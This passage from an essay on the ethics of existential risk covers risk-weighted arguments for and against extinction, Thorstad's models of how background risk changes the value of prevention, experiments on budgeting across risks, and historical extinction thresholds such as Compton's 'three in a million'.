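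Mogensen simplifies the problem to a choice between certain extinction and survival, and finds that extinction is better once the exponent exceeds about 1.38. The table shows how much each future contributes to the risk-weighted value of survival. Certain extinction is worth 10⁴, which is negligible here.

| Exponent of r | Long and miserable | Middling | Long and happy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
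| 1 | −1.0 × 10¹² | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁴ | 9.9 × 10¹³ |
| 1.38 | −1.38 × 10¹² | 10¹¹ | 1.26 × 10¹² | About 0 |
| 1.5 | −1.5 × 10¹² | 10¹¹ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | −1.1 × 10¹² |
| 2 | −2.0 × 10¹² | 10¹¹ | 10⁹ | −1.9 × 10¹² |

An exponent of 2 doubles the weight of the miserable future and divides the weight of the happy future by 100,000. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but that is not nearly enough to offset the change in weights.

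Pettigrew's argument depends on the long miserable future. Without it, survival could never turn out worse than extinction, and every risk function would favour survival. In the running example, the empty future was the worst outcome, so giving it more weight made extinction less acceptable. Pettigrew's model includes a future worse than extinction, so extra weight on the worst outcome counts in favour of extinction instead.

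This makes the probability of misery crucial, and one in 10 million is only an assumption. With an exponent of 2, survival is better than certain extinction if the chance of misery is below about one in 200 million, because the middling future then outweighs the miserable one. The result also depends on the chance of the happy future. If that were 1 per cent and the chance of misery stayed the same, the exponent would have to exceed about 3.25 for extinction to be better, which is more caution than Buchak considers reasonable. If the chance of misery rose in proportion, to one in 10,000, an exponent of about 1.87 would be enough.

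Pettigrew's result holds whatever the initial chance of extinction and however much the donation changes that chance. He also considers that art, science and other achievements might make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. With an exponent of 1.5, this would reverse the result if it made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. With an exponent of 1.6, even making the happy future eight times as valuable would not reverse it.

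Someone might also say that humanity's existence is good in itself, which would raise the value of both long futures. Pettigrew replies that we value humanity for what it can do, and that people in the miserable future never fulfil that potential.

The result is less secure if donations also improve the odds of a good future given survival. With an exponent of 1.5, a small improvement in those odds makes the Happy Future Fund the better choice, but with an exponent of 2, the Quiet End Foundation remains better even if the miserable future becomes nine times less likely relative to the middling one.

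Suppose that, in the running example, expansion has a 20 per cent chance of producing 10²⁴ lives of misery that each count as −1 instead of 1. With r(x) = x², the break-even probability falls from almost 100 per cent to 41 per cent. Even with no risk of extinction, the risky course isn't worth taking if the chance that expansion goes badly is above about 29 per cent. Under expected value, that threshold is 50 per cent.

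### Whose attitude to risk should count?

Pettigrew first argues that risk-averse people should follow their own attitude to risk in moral choices, so this argument applies only to them. He then argues that the rest of us should be cautious too, because of the people our choices affect.

Pettigrew imagines eight mountaineers roped together below a dangerous stretch. If the leader falls, she will pull everyone down. She can't consult the others, but she knows that all eight put the same value on reaching the summit and on avoiding injury. She also knows that three would turn back and five would go on. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which suggests that the more cautious attitudes in a group deserve extra weight. Most people are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too, so he thinks we may all have to choose as a fairly cautious person would.

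His principle is weaker than Buchak's. We may take a risk for someone despite a one-in-a-million chance that they would object to it, and a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people consider them too dangerous. The principle applies only when the choice might harm someone.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) explain the climbing case differently in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply to Pettigrew published in the same issue of *The Monist* as his paper. They suggest that the leader should turn back because she shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's general attitude to risk. They see little reason to adopt a person's attitude to risk when deciding what would benefit them, if that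 attitude is only a personal judgement about how to pursue one's goals.

Mogensen shows that respecting each person's attitude to risk can conflict with producing the better total. In the example, Afryea and Beom-seok both have the risk function x², and one of 100 tickets will determine their welfare. In the table, everyone gets a bonus of 0.005 under plan A.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
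|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: Afryea | 2.005 | 5.005 | 0.005 |
| Plan A: Beom-seok | 0.005 | 2.005 | 2.005 |
| Plan B: Afryea | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Plan B: Beom-seok | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Plan B is worth 2 to Afryea and 0.05 to Beom-seok, while plan A is worth 1.995 and 0.029, so both would choose plan B for themselves. But the total is 0.01 higher under plan A, whichever ticket comes up.

To respect what each of them would accept, we should choose plan B, which is certain to have the lower total. Mogensen concludes that this kind of respect limits how we may treat people but doesn't determine which outcomes are better. It is therefore an odd basis for an argument addressed to people who care only about how good outcomes are.

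Pettigrew discusses a similar conflict and replies that, under any plausible decision theory that values outcomes by total welfare, we should choose an option guaranteed to produce more of it. This is a good defence of adding up welfare first and then applying a risk function to the total. However, it means overruling both people whose attitudes we were supposed to respect. Pettigrew attributes the conflict to differences in people's attitudes to risk, but Afryea and Beom-seok have the same attitude.

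Choices about extinction create a further difficulty, because most of the people affected may never exist. As Mogensen points out, a person who exists only if humanity survives has no welfare level in futures where she doesn't exist. We therefore can't calculate the gamble's risk-weighted value for her, or add up the results for everyone. Total welfare is still defined in every future, so we can apply a risk function to it, but this is the method that overrules Afryea and Beom-seok.

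Our choices can also affect future people's attitudes to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone deciding when to have a child. A child born now would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up averse to risk. A different child, born ten years later, would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. If the parent has the first child, waiting would have been the right choice by that child's attitude to risk, and if the parent waits, having the first child would have been right by the second child's attitude.

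We could judge each option by the attitudes to risk of the people who would exist if we chose it. But then a parent might have to raise a child in a slightly worse place because a child there would grow up to like taking risks, and so would rate the same uncertain life more highly. Pettigrew would avoid these puzzles if every possible future population were averse to risk in the same way, which Kowalczyk and Venkatesh consider unlikely.

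None of this undermines his first argument. Someone who is personally averse to risk and applies that attitude to total welfare still has to address the four futures.

### Is extinction the safe option?

Pettigrew's model gives extinction a single certain value. Mogensen objects that this holds only if nothing that matters survives us. If animals live on or machines succeed us, the value of extinction is uncertain, just as the value of human survival is, and a future run by machines may be harder to predict than a human one.

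He adds that uncertainty about the rest of the universe can change the result even if extinction leaves the Earth lifeless. Suppose you can add 2 units to total welfare for certain, or take an even chance of adding 1 or 4. With r(x) = x², the sure option is better, with a value of 2 compared with 1.75 for the gamble. Now suppose the universe already contains 0, 5 or 10 units, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If you apply the risk function to the whole total, the gamble is better, with a value of 5.57 compared with 5.40 for the sure option.

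Mogensen applies this to Pettigrew's model. He supposes that the rest of the universe has a 60 per cent chance of being worth zero, a 20 per cent chance of being worth −10²⁵ and a 20 per cent chance of being worth 10²⁵. Survival is then better than extinction for every whole-number exponent up to 21.

In the original model, the happy future is at the top of the ranking, where x² turns a chance of one in 100,000 into one in ten billion. With the background included, a happy human future could also occur in an otherwise terrible universe. It then raises the chance of reaching that level of total value from 80 per cent to very slightly more. Around 80 per cent, x² changes almost in proportion to small changes in probability, so it matters again that the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one.

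Mogensen calls his background figures very crude, and they matter because their spread is about a million times the value at stake on Earth. Anyone who accepts this argument for survival in Pettigrew's model must also accept that the same background uncertainty removes most of the caution that risk weighting had added in the running example. With r(x) = x² and lives counted equally, it raises the break-even probability from 1 − 10⁻⁵ to 1 − 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

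### Reducing later risks instead

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also question whether ending humanity would be the best way to avoid a miserable future. We could instead work against permanent tyranny, war or factory farming. For the same reduction in the chance of misery, making middling and happy futures more likely is better than making extinction more likely, whatever our attitude to risk. Such work would also help people alive now.

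Direct prevention might be much harder, since the same threats can return. But the peaceful extinction in Pettigrew's model may not be possible. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, admits that success would require everyone to take part. More realistic ways to hasten extinction, such as building weapons for a future war or rushing to develop dangerous AI, could leave survivors in a worse world. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh therefore think that trying to end humanity might make the long miserable future more likely.

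They still find that risk weighting can weaken the case for waiting. Suppose we and the inhabitants of another planet share the same fate, with a 70 per cent chance of a utopia worth 100 on each planet and a 30 per cent chance of a dystopia worth −100 on each. With r(x) = x², this gamble is worth −2 on one planet, so we would prefer extinction there. If we die out now, the other planet faces the gamble alone. If we wait, we have an even chance of developing a way to prevent civilisation there before ending our own.

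Waiting has a risk-weighted value of −15.5, compared with −2 for dying out now, even though it might let us prevent a second gamble that we consider unacceptable. The chance of reaching the other planet adds a middle outcome worth 0 and halves the chance of the best outcome from 70 to 35 per cent. Because probabilities are squared, the best outcome's weight falls from 0.49 to 0.12, while the worst outcome's weight falls less sharply, from 0.51 to 0.28. Someone who wants extinction because of risk might therefore refuse to wait for a chance to prevent the same risk elsewhere.

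Pettigrew doesn't recommend giving money to hasten extinction. He expects many readers to take his argument as a reason to reject the total view or the idea that only outcomes matter, but says he doesn't know what conclusion to draw. He hopes the argument will lead people to think more carefully about the role of risk in moral decisions.

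## How the level of risk changes the value of reducing it

The value of preventing extinction this century depends on how long humanity would then last, and so on the risks it would face afterwards. Many people who want to spend more on prevention think the risk is high. Toby Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the median estimate at a 2008 Oxford conference was a 19 per cent chance of extinction. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that such figures usually weaken the case for prevention, although they seem to strengthen it.

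### The same risk in every century

Thorstad starts from a simple model of Ord's. Each century that humanity survives has value v, every century carries the same extinction risk r, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The chance of surviving two centuries is (1 − r)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − r)³, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

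The whole future is worth only 4v, the value of four centuries, if the risk is 20 per cent, and 999v if it is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival brings this century's v plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The gain is

f × r × v/r = fv.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20 per cent risk and halving a 2 per cent risk are each worth half a century. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut is more likely to prevent extinction, but the expected future it saves is shorter. Removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one extra century. A proportional cut of one part in a trillion is worth a trillionth of a century, or a hundredth of a life at ten billion lives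 per century.

If we instead reduce the risk by a fixed amount d, the gain is d × v/r, which is smaller when the risk is higher. If d is 0.001 (a tenth of a percentage point), the gain is 0.005v when r is 0.2 and 0.5v, a hundred times as much, when r is 0.002.

Which formula we need depends on how the cost of reducing a risk varies with its size. If halving a risk costs about the same whatever its size, the level of risk doesn't affect how good an investment prevention is, but if each percentage point of reduction costs the same, prevention is a worse investment in a more dangerous world. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán prefers proportional cuts because they build in diminishing returns.

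Longer-lasting cuts help less than we might expect. Eliminating all risk for the next ten centuries is worth ten centuries. Cutting the risk by a fraction f in every future century is worth

f/(1 − f) × v/r.

If the risk is 20 per cent, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century. Permanently cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries, but no known policy could achieve that.

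### When later centuries are worth more

The simple model gives every century the same value, but later centuries would be worth more if civilisation grew. Thorstad considers futures in which the value of the Nth century is N, N² or N³ times v. The table shows the value of a 10 per cent proportional cut in this century's risk in each case.

| Value of the Nth century | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
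|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| N × v | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| N² × v | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| N³ × v | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth makes prevention more valuable at every level of risk, but the increase is far larger when the risk is low, because the most valuable centuries are distant ones that a high-risk civilisation is unlikely to reach. If century N is worth N × v, the gain from prevention is fv/r, so dividing the risk r by ten multiplies the gain by ten. If century N is worth N³ × v, the same change multiplies the gain by about a thousand.

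Tarsney's model of space settlement produces roughly cubic growth, but Thorstad points out that settlement must begin soon to have this effect, because it is unlikely ever to begin if humanity first spends a long time at high risk.

Exponential growth in value can outweigh any constant risk. If r is the risk per century and each century is worth at least 1/(1 − r) times the one before, the expected value of the future has no limit. At a 20 per cent risk, this requires growth of only 25 per cent a century, or about 0.2 per cent a year. But Thorstad thinks we should not expect such growth to last for ever. At 2.1 per cent a year, income per person would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries. Multiplying a person's money by a million also would not multiply their welfare by a million.

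### A short period of danger

Someone who believes that today's risk is high can still argue that preventing catastrophe is enormously valuable if they think the danger is temporary. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, new technology has made the next few centuries dangerous, but if humanity survives them, it will learn to control the technology and then be safe for a very long time.

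Suppose the danger lasts N centuries, each with risk r, and that the future after that is worth S. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Humanity must then get through the other N − 1 dangerous centuries to reach safety. The gain from reaching it more often is

f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S,

and the dangerous centuries themselves add less than fv. The next table gives the total for a 10 per cent cut when the risk during the dangerous period is 20 per cent a century.

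| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

For reducing a high risk to be very valuable, the danger must therefore be brief and the later risk tiny. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of death every day. One has to survive only a weekend and can then expect a long life, so she should spend heavily on staying alive. The other has to survive a whole year. She will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she would do better to enjoy the days she has.

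If the danger is brief, a higher risk can make a proportional cut more valuable. The value of the cut is roughly proportional to r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹, where r is the risk per century and N is the number of dangerous centuries, and this product is largest when r equals 1/N. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 per cent a century, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth 16v when r is 20 per cent and 25v when r is 50 per cent. Thorstad's result therefore depends on the danger lasting for many centuries, not on this century being dangerous.

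Muñoz Morán gives an example that shows how much the value of reducing risk now depends on later risk. The annual risk is 0.2229 per cent, or about 20 per cent a century, and a policy halves it for five years. If the risk then returns to its original level for ever, the policy is worth 2.5 years of human life at today's scale. If the risk instead falls to 0.01 per cent a year after the first century, and the universe lasts 10,000 years, the same policy is worth about 29 years.

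### Will the danger pass?

Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares civilisation to a young person and thinks it may become more prudent, patient and united as it matures. Thorstad replies that such changes are unlikely to reduce the risk enough. A country with 5 per cent of the world's population that began to care about everyone on Earth, instead of only its own citizens, would consider twenty times as many people. That would give it more reason to prevent extinction, but the argument works only if the risk falls by a factor of thousands.

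Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more precise argument in 2020, using a growth model in which society divides its workers and researchers between producing consumer goods and producing safety. Consumption raises the risk of extinction and safety lowers it. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose by dying, so they move resources into safety. The risk may rise for several centuries, but under a range of assumptions it eventually falls towards zero so quickly that humanity has a real chance of lasting for billions of years.

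Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments that the danger is temporary, but he questions its assumptions. Most people who think the risk is high blame technologies such as engineered pathogens, rather than consumption. Safety research can also create risks, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect one towards it. And Aschenbrenner's result describes what a society would do if it spent its resources in the best way, but each country bears only part of the loss from extinction, so it has an incentive to leave prevention to others. A commenter in the forum discussion *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggests that the conclusion depends mainly on safety research reducing risk exponentially and fast, but had not checked this.

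Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at only one in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that a small colony on Mars would survive a hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth, or a pathogen that its makers could also send to Mars. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but building them would take millennia, which is too long because the dangerous period has to be short.

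Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that artificial intelligence could end the danger. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to his work, gives this possibility some weight. It distinguishes recurring risks, such as nuclear war, from the risk of a single transition, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI, which humanity may not have to face again if it survives. A benign superintelligence might also suppress the other threats permanently. The essay gives a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will secure our long-term survival, but acknowledges that this is a subjective judgement.

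Even a small chance of lasting safety greatly increases the expected value of reducing risk. Suppose we are 95 per cent confident that the risk will stay at 20 per cent a century for ever, and 5 per cent confident that it will fall to one in a million after two centuries. A 10 per cent cut is worth 0.1v in the first case and about 16,000v in the second. The average is about 800v, nearly all of it from the second case. That case contributes more than the first unless our confidence in lasting safety is below one in 160,000. Thorstad's doubts about each route to safety are reasonable, but they don't justify putting the chance that low.

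The same reply also objects to using a single fixed rate of extinction. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used a rate of 0.1 per cent a year, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this rate is at least ten times too high. If Stern's rate and a tenth of it are equally likely, the chance of lasting 10,000 years rises to 18 per cent. The expected future is then much longer, but in the simple model a proportional cut in risk is still worth fv, because it is worth that at either rate. The value of reducing risk increases only if later centuries are worth more, or if we can reduce the risk by a fixed amount.

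### Three errors in published estimates

In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad applies similar reasoning to published calculations. The paper later appeared in the journal *Ethics* as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024).

One error is to confuse the risk in a single century with the risk over the whole future. Bostrom's estimate of 100 million lives for a cut of 10⁻⁸ assumed that humanity would otherwise last a billion years. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, humanity would need a risk of just under two in a million per century, about 100,000 times lower than many longtermists think it is now. If we take 10⁻⁸ off this century's risk alone, the simple model gives a much smaller gain. Bostrom's future contains a billion lives a century, so at a constant 20 per cent risk the gain is

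10⁻⁸ × 10⁹/0.2 = 50 lives.

At a constant 0.1 per cent risk it is 10,000 lives.

A low chance of surviving the full billion years can also make the expected number of future lives seem smaller than it is. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* considers a risk of one in 100,000 every thousand years, which leaves only a 0.0045 per cent chance of reaching the end. But a civilisation with that risk would last a hundred million years on average, a tenth of the full period, so its expected number of lives is about 10¹⁵, only ten times lower than Bostrom's figure.

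Keeping risk low over such a period would require extraordinary cooperation between generations. Thorstad notes that if one generation runs a one in ten risk, 100,000 generations that had each accepted a one in a million risk would have to eliminate theirs completely to compensate. No generation can monitor or punish later ones.

Another error is to consider one danger and ignore the rest. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent, for example from 2 per cent to 1.98 per cent. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. Thorstad adds the other extinction risks, any of which could end humanity even if the programme succeeded. If b is the biological risk per century and r the total risk, a permanent 1 per cent cut in b adds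 about

10¹² × 0.01b/r²

years of life. If the cut lasts for only one century, r² becomes r and the gain is smaller. The table uses the highest biological risk from each of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three models, which is the most favourable case for the programme, and a total risk of 20 per cent a century.

| Biological risk per century | Original cost per year of life | With other risks, permanent cut | With other risks, cut for one century |
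|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.13 | $50 | $250 |
| 0.014% | $18 | $7,100 | $36,000 |
| 0.008% | $31 | $12,500 | $62,500 |

The best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100, and only one of the recalculated figures is lower than that. Governments often value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so several of the figures would still be acceptable to them. If the total risk is 1 per cent instead of 20 per cent, a permanent cut costs about the same per year of life saved as in the original estimate, and the one-century cut in the middle row costs about $1,800.

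The remaining error is to assume that people will fill all the space available to them. As noted earlier, falling birth rates could leave only 20 to 30 billion people still to be born. Thorstad also tests Tarsney's much more hopeful model, in which people settle space at a tenth of the speed of light. Real settlers might stay on a new planet until it became crowded. If each colony waits a thousand years before people move on to a star five light years away, settlement spreads at only one two-hundredth of the speed of light. Preventing extinction is then better than public health spending only if the annual risk is below about one in 69,000, a threshold almost ten times stricter than Tarsney's. At Tarsney's threshold, where the two were equally good in his model, public health is 500 times as good under this slower settlement.

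### Risks faced together

When we choose which of several risks to reduce, a high risk is often the better target.

Suppose humanity faces two independent dangers this century, one with a 50 per cent chance of causing extinction and the other with a 10 per cent chance. The chance of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 per cent. We can take ten percentage points off either one. Removing the smaller danger raises the chance of survival to 50 per cent. Reducing the larger one from 50 to 40 per cent raises it to 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 per cent.

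Suppose we face two dangers, one with a 50 per cent chance of killing us and the other with a 10 per cent chance. Taking ten points off either risk would save us from that danger equally often, but we benefit only if the other danger doesn't kill us. We have a 90 per cent chance of surviving the smaller danger and only a 50 per cent chance of surviving the larger, so reducing the larger risk is worth more. This difference depends on the dangers being independent. If they could never both happen, our chance of survival would be 40 per cent, and taking ten points off either risk would raise it to 50 per cent.

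Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, work out how to divide a budget among such dangers. For each danger, they divide the chance of surviving it by the amount a dollar adds to that chance. Money should go first to the danger with the lowest ratio, and then to others as its ratio rises to match theirs. If $1 million buys one percentage point on either danger in our example, the first $40 million should all go to the larger one.

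Suppose humanity faces two dangers, with a 4 per cent chance of surviving the first and a 40 per cent chance of surviving the second. Raising the first chance to 9 per cent is better than raising the second to 80 per cent, because it brings the chance of surviving both to 3.6 per cent rather than 3.2 per cent.

Elga and colleagues tested whether people recognise that the level of a risk changes the value of reducing it. In their first experiment, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among three dangers. Participants rightly gave more to dangers that money could reduce easily, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little weight to how likely humanity was to survive each danger. Two further groups, totalling 1,289 participants, saw the same problems described in terms of the chance of avoiding each disaster. One of these groups also saw how many times the full budget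 would multiply that chance. Neither presentation improved the answers, and 59 per cent of the people shown the multipliers failed a comprehension check.

Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each with its effect on the total risk, so that nobody has to compare projects one by one. They have not tested this on policymakers. In their tasks, each extra dollar bought the same reduction in risk, whereas real projects usually have diminishing returns.

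These results are consistent with Thorstad's. If we reduce one risk by an amount d, the gain is d times the chance of surviving every other risk, times the value of what follows. A high risk elsewhere, in this century or a later one, reduces that gain. A high level of the risk we are working on does not reduce the gain, and increases it if our efforts remove a fixed fraction of that risk. Suppose later centuries each carry a 0.2 per cent risk. Halving this century's risk is then worth 0.5v if that risk is also 0.2 per cent, and 50v if it is 20 per cent. If every century carries a 20 per cent risk, halving this century's is again worth 0.5v.

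### Paying to remove a bullet

A well-known puzzle about Russian roulette shows that the level of risk can also affect how much we should be willing to pay to reduce it. In the puzzle, you must put a six-chamber revolver to your head and pull the trigger once. In one version, the gun holds four bullets and you can pay to remove one. In the other, it holds a single bullet and you can pay to remove it. In which version would you pay more?

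It is tempting to pay more to remove the only bullet, since you would then be certain to live. But either payment raises your chance of survival by one in six. Suppose you have $300,000, money has no value to you once you are dead, and your utility if you live is proportional to the money you have left. With four bullets, the most you should pay is the amount x for which

3/6 × (300,000 − x) = 2/6 × 300,000,

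which is $100,000. With one bullet, the amount y satisfies 300,000 − y = 5/6 × 300,000, so you should pay at most $50,000.

The difference arises because money is useful to you only if you survive. After you remove one of four bullets, you still have an even chance of dying, so giving up $100,000 costs you only $50,000 on average. After you remove the only bullet, you are sure to live, so giving up $100,000 costs you the full amount. The assumption that utility is proportional to money determines only the amounts. You should pay more in the four-bullet case as long as you prefer life to death and more money to less.

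If you cared as much about money for your heirs as about money for yourself, losing a dollar would matter equally to you whether you lived or died, and you should pay the same in both cases. But human extinction leaves no heirs. Money saved for the next century is worthless if nobody survives to use it, so when the risk is high, we give up less by spending those savings on prevention. This doesn't apply to money that people would otherwise enjoy before the catastrophe.

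### Extinction risk and impatience

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask how much less people should value a future benefit than money they can enjoy now, given that they might not live to receive the benefit. In each period of their model, a person dies with probability m, and humanity dies out with probability M. Someone who cares only about herself treats the two dangers alike, since either would kill her, so she multiplies the value of each further period by (1 − m)(1 − M).

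A parent who cares about all her descendants can protect her plans against her own death, because her children will enjoy what she does not. If births exactly replace deaths, her factor is 1 − M. Having children gives no protection against extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that learning that extinction is more likely would make such a person more impatient than learning that she will probably die young. Her impatience depends on the risk she believes she faces, which may differ from the real one.

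A benefit 50 years away keeps 95 per cent of its value if people believe that the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, but only 61 per cent if they come to believe that it is 1 per cent. Growiec and Prettner think this could lead to a vicious circle, in which warnings about extinction make people focus more on the present and invest less in prevention, which raises the risk further. They make an exception for policies that people believe will lower the risk, because people can support such a policy and become more patient at the same time.

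That exception covers much of what we normally mean by prevention. Growiec and Prettner derive how people discount the future, but their model does not include a choice about how much to spend on safety. With a constant population, their factor of 1 − M is the same as Thorstad's 1 − r, and his result for proportional cuts applies. A higher risk reduces the value of the future, but it also makes an immediate proportional cut more likely to prevent extinction, and the two effects cancel. The paradox is more convincing for prevention that takes decades to work, since extinction might come first, and for policies that remove a fixed amount of risk. Growiec and Prettner's paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show that warnings about extinction make people less patient.

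### A risk in every century of the running example

In the running example, the stagnant future lasted a million years without any risk of extinction. Suppose instead that both populated futures carry the same risk in every century, except that expansion makes humanity safe after 200 centuries. Until then, ten billion people live in each century that humanity survives. If we count lives, the results are as follows.

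| Risk per century | Expected lives if stagnant | Expected lives if expanding | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10¹⁴ | 10²⁴ | 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1% | 10¹² | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1 − 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10% | 9 × 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 99.99 per cent |
| 15% | 5.7 × 10¹⁰ | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 12 per cent |
| 20% | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | One in a million |

A risk of 1 per cent makes the gamble look even better, because the stagnant future never becomes safe and loses 99 per cent of its expected lives. At 20 per cent, humanity has almost no chance of lasting 200 centuries. Expansion then adds only about 40,000 expected lives to the 40 billion expected under stagnation, which is not worth even a small extra risk of extinction now. But if expansion could make humanity safe within 20 centuries, the chance of lasting that long would be about 1 per cent, and expansion would again be worth attempting even if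 it made extinction almost certain.

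## How much extinction risk a benefit can justify

The best-known numerical limit on a risk of extinction comes from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. By 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later led the project, had considered whether a nuclear explosion would set the atmosphere on fire. Several physicists did the calculations and, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, found this "incredibly impossible".

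The famous figure appeared in 1959, when the writer Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, who had led the project's Metallurgical Laboratory. Accounts of her article disagree. Horgan, in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, reports that Compton approved the 1945 Trinity test after calculating the odds of a runaway reaction at slightly less than one in three million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* instead describes a limit nine times as high, with Compton willing to go ahead only if the chance was below three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Horgan he had been completely certain that the bomb would not ignite the air.

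"Three in a million" is therefore at best a threshold that Compton recalled fourteen years after the test, and it is weak evidence of what the physicists believed in 1945. About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so a risk at that threshold meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Compton also told Buck that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Anyone who thinks extinction is that bad needs to explain why three in a million is low enough, especially as Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

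Particle colliders later raised a similar worry. Phil Goetz, who proposed the card game discussed earlier, compared two estimates of the risk from the Large Hadron Collider. One was an upper limit of one in 50 million, attributed to the astronomer Martin Rees. The other was one in 10³¹, which Goetz took from the collider's safety review. According to the review, cosmic rays hitting the Sun have already repeated the whole experimental programme about a billion times without destroying the Sun.

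With seven billion people alive, a one in 50 million risk of extinction amounts to 140 expected deaths. Few people would approve an experiment that they expected to kill 140 bystanders. Almost anyone would accept a risk of one in 10³¹, but Goetz doubted that a physics argument could justify so much confidence. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and a one in a million chance of disaster given such a mistake, the risk is at least one in a billion, however low the calculated figure.

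### A 1 per cent gain for a 1 per cent risk

A limit on risk alone leaves out the benefit. Goetz argued that, for someone who maximises expected utility, a 1 per cent gain in utility balances about a 1 per cent chance of destroying everything. If her utility is 1 now and 0 after the destruction, the highest risk she should accept for the gain satisfies

(1 − p) × 1.01 = 1,

so p is 0.99 per cent.

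The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show which benefits raise utility by 1 per cent. Goetz suggested that society already runs small risks of extinction for things like better computer graphics, and that this may be rational. As with the card game, anyone who would refuse to accept an almost 1 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for better graphics should conclude that better graphics raise their utility by far less than 1 per cent.

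If society keeps accepting the same risk of extinction in exchange for a benefit, extinction eventually becomes certain. Even if it took a risk of only three in a million once every century, humanity would last 33 million years on average, a small fraction of the time the Earth will remain habitable.

### When the safe course is also dangerous

One reply to Goetz was that refusing to trade against extinction doesn't make the risk go away. The running example has so far mostly assumed that the safe course carries no risk. Suppose instead that it has a probability q of ending in the empty future. Let R be the stagnant future's gain over the empty one, divided by the expanding future's gain over the empty one. The two courses are equally good when

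(1 − p) = (1 − q) × R,

which gives

**p\* = 1 − (1 − q)R.**

The table shows the break-even probability for several values of R and q. Six per cent is the specialists' median estimate of extinction risk this century, and one in six is Ord's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe.

| R | q = 0 | q = 6% | q = 1 in 6 | q = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 7% | 17.5% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 15% | 25% | 46% |
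| 0.5 | 50% | 53% | 58% | 70% |

The danger of the safe course affects p\* most when the risky course offers little extra value. If the stagnant future is already 99 per cent as good as the expanded one, almost the only reason to take the risky course is to escape the danger of the safe one, and p\* is close to q. When we count lives in the running example, R is only 10⁻¹⁰, so p\* is close to 1 whatever q is.

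The table assumes that the risky course removes the background danger, so p covers every way that course could end in extinction. A new technology might instead leave the old dangers in place. Humanity would then face them on either course, so the factor 1 − q cancels out and the highest risk we should add is 1 − R. At R = 0.99 that is 1 per cent, even if the background risk is 40 per cent. We therefore need evidence that a new technology would reduce existing dangers before we use them as an argument for accepting its risk.

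### Economic growth at a risk of extinction

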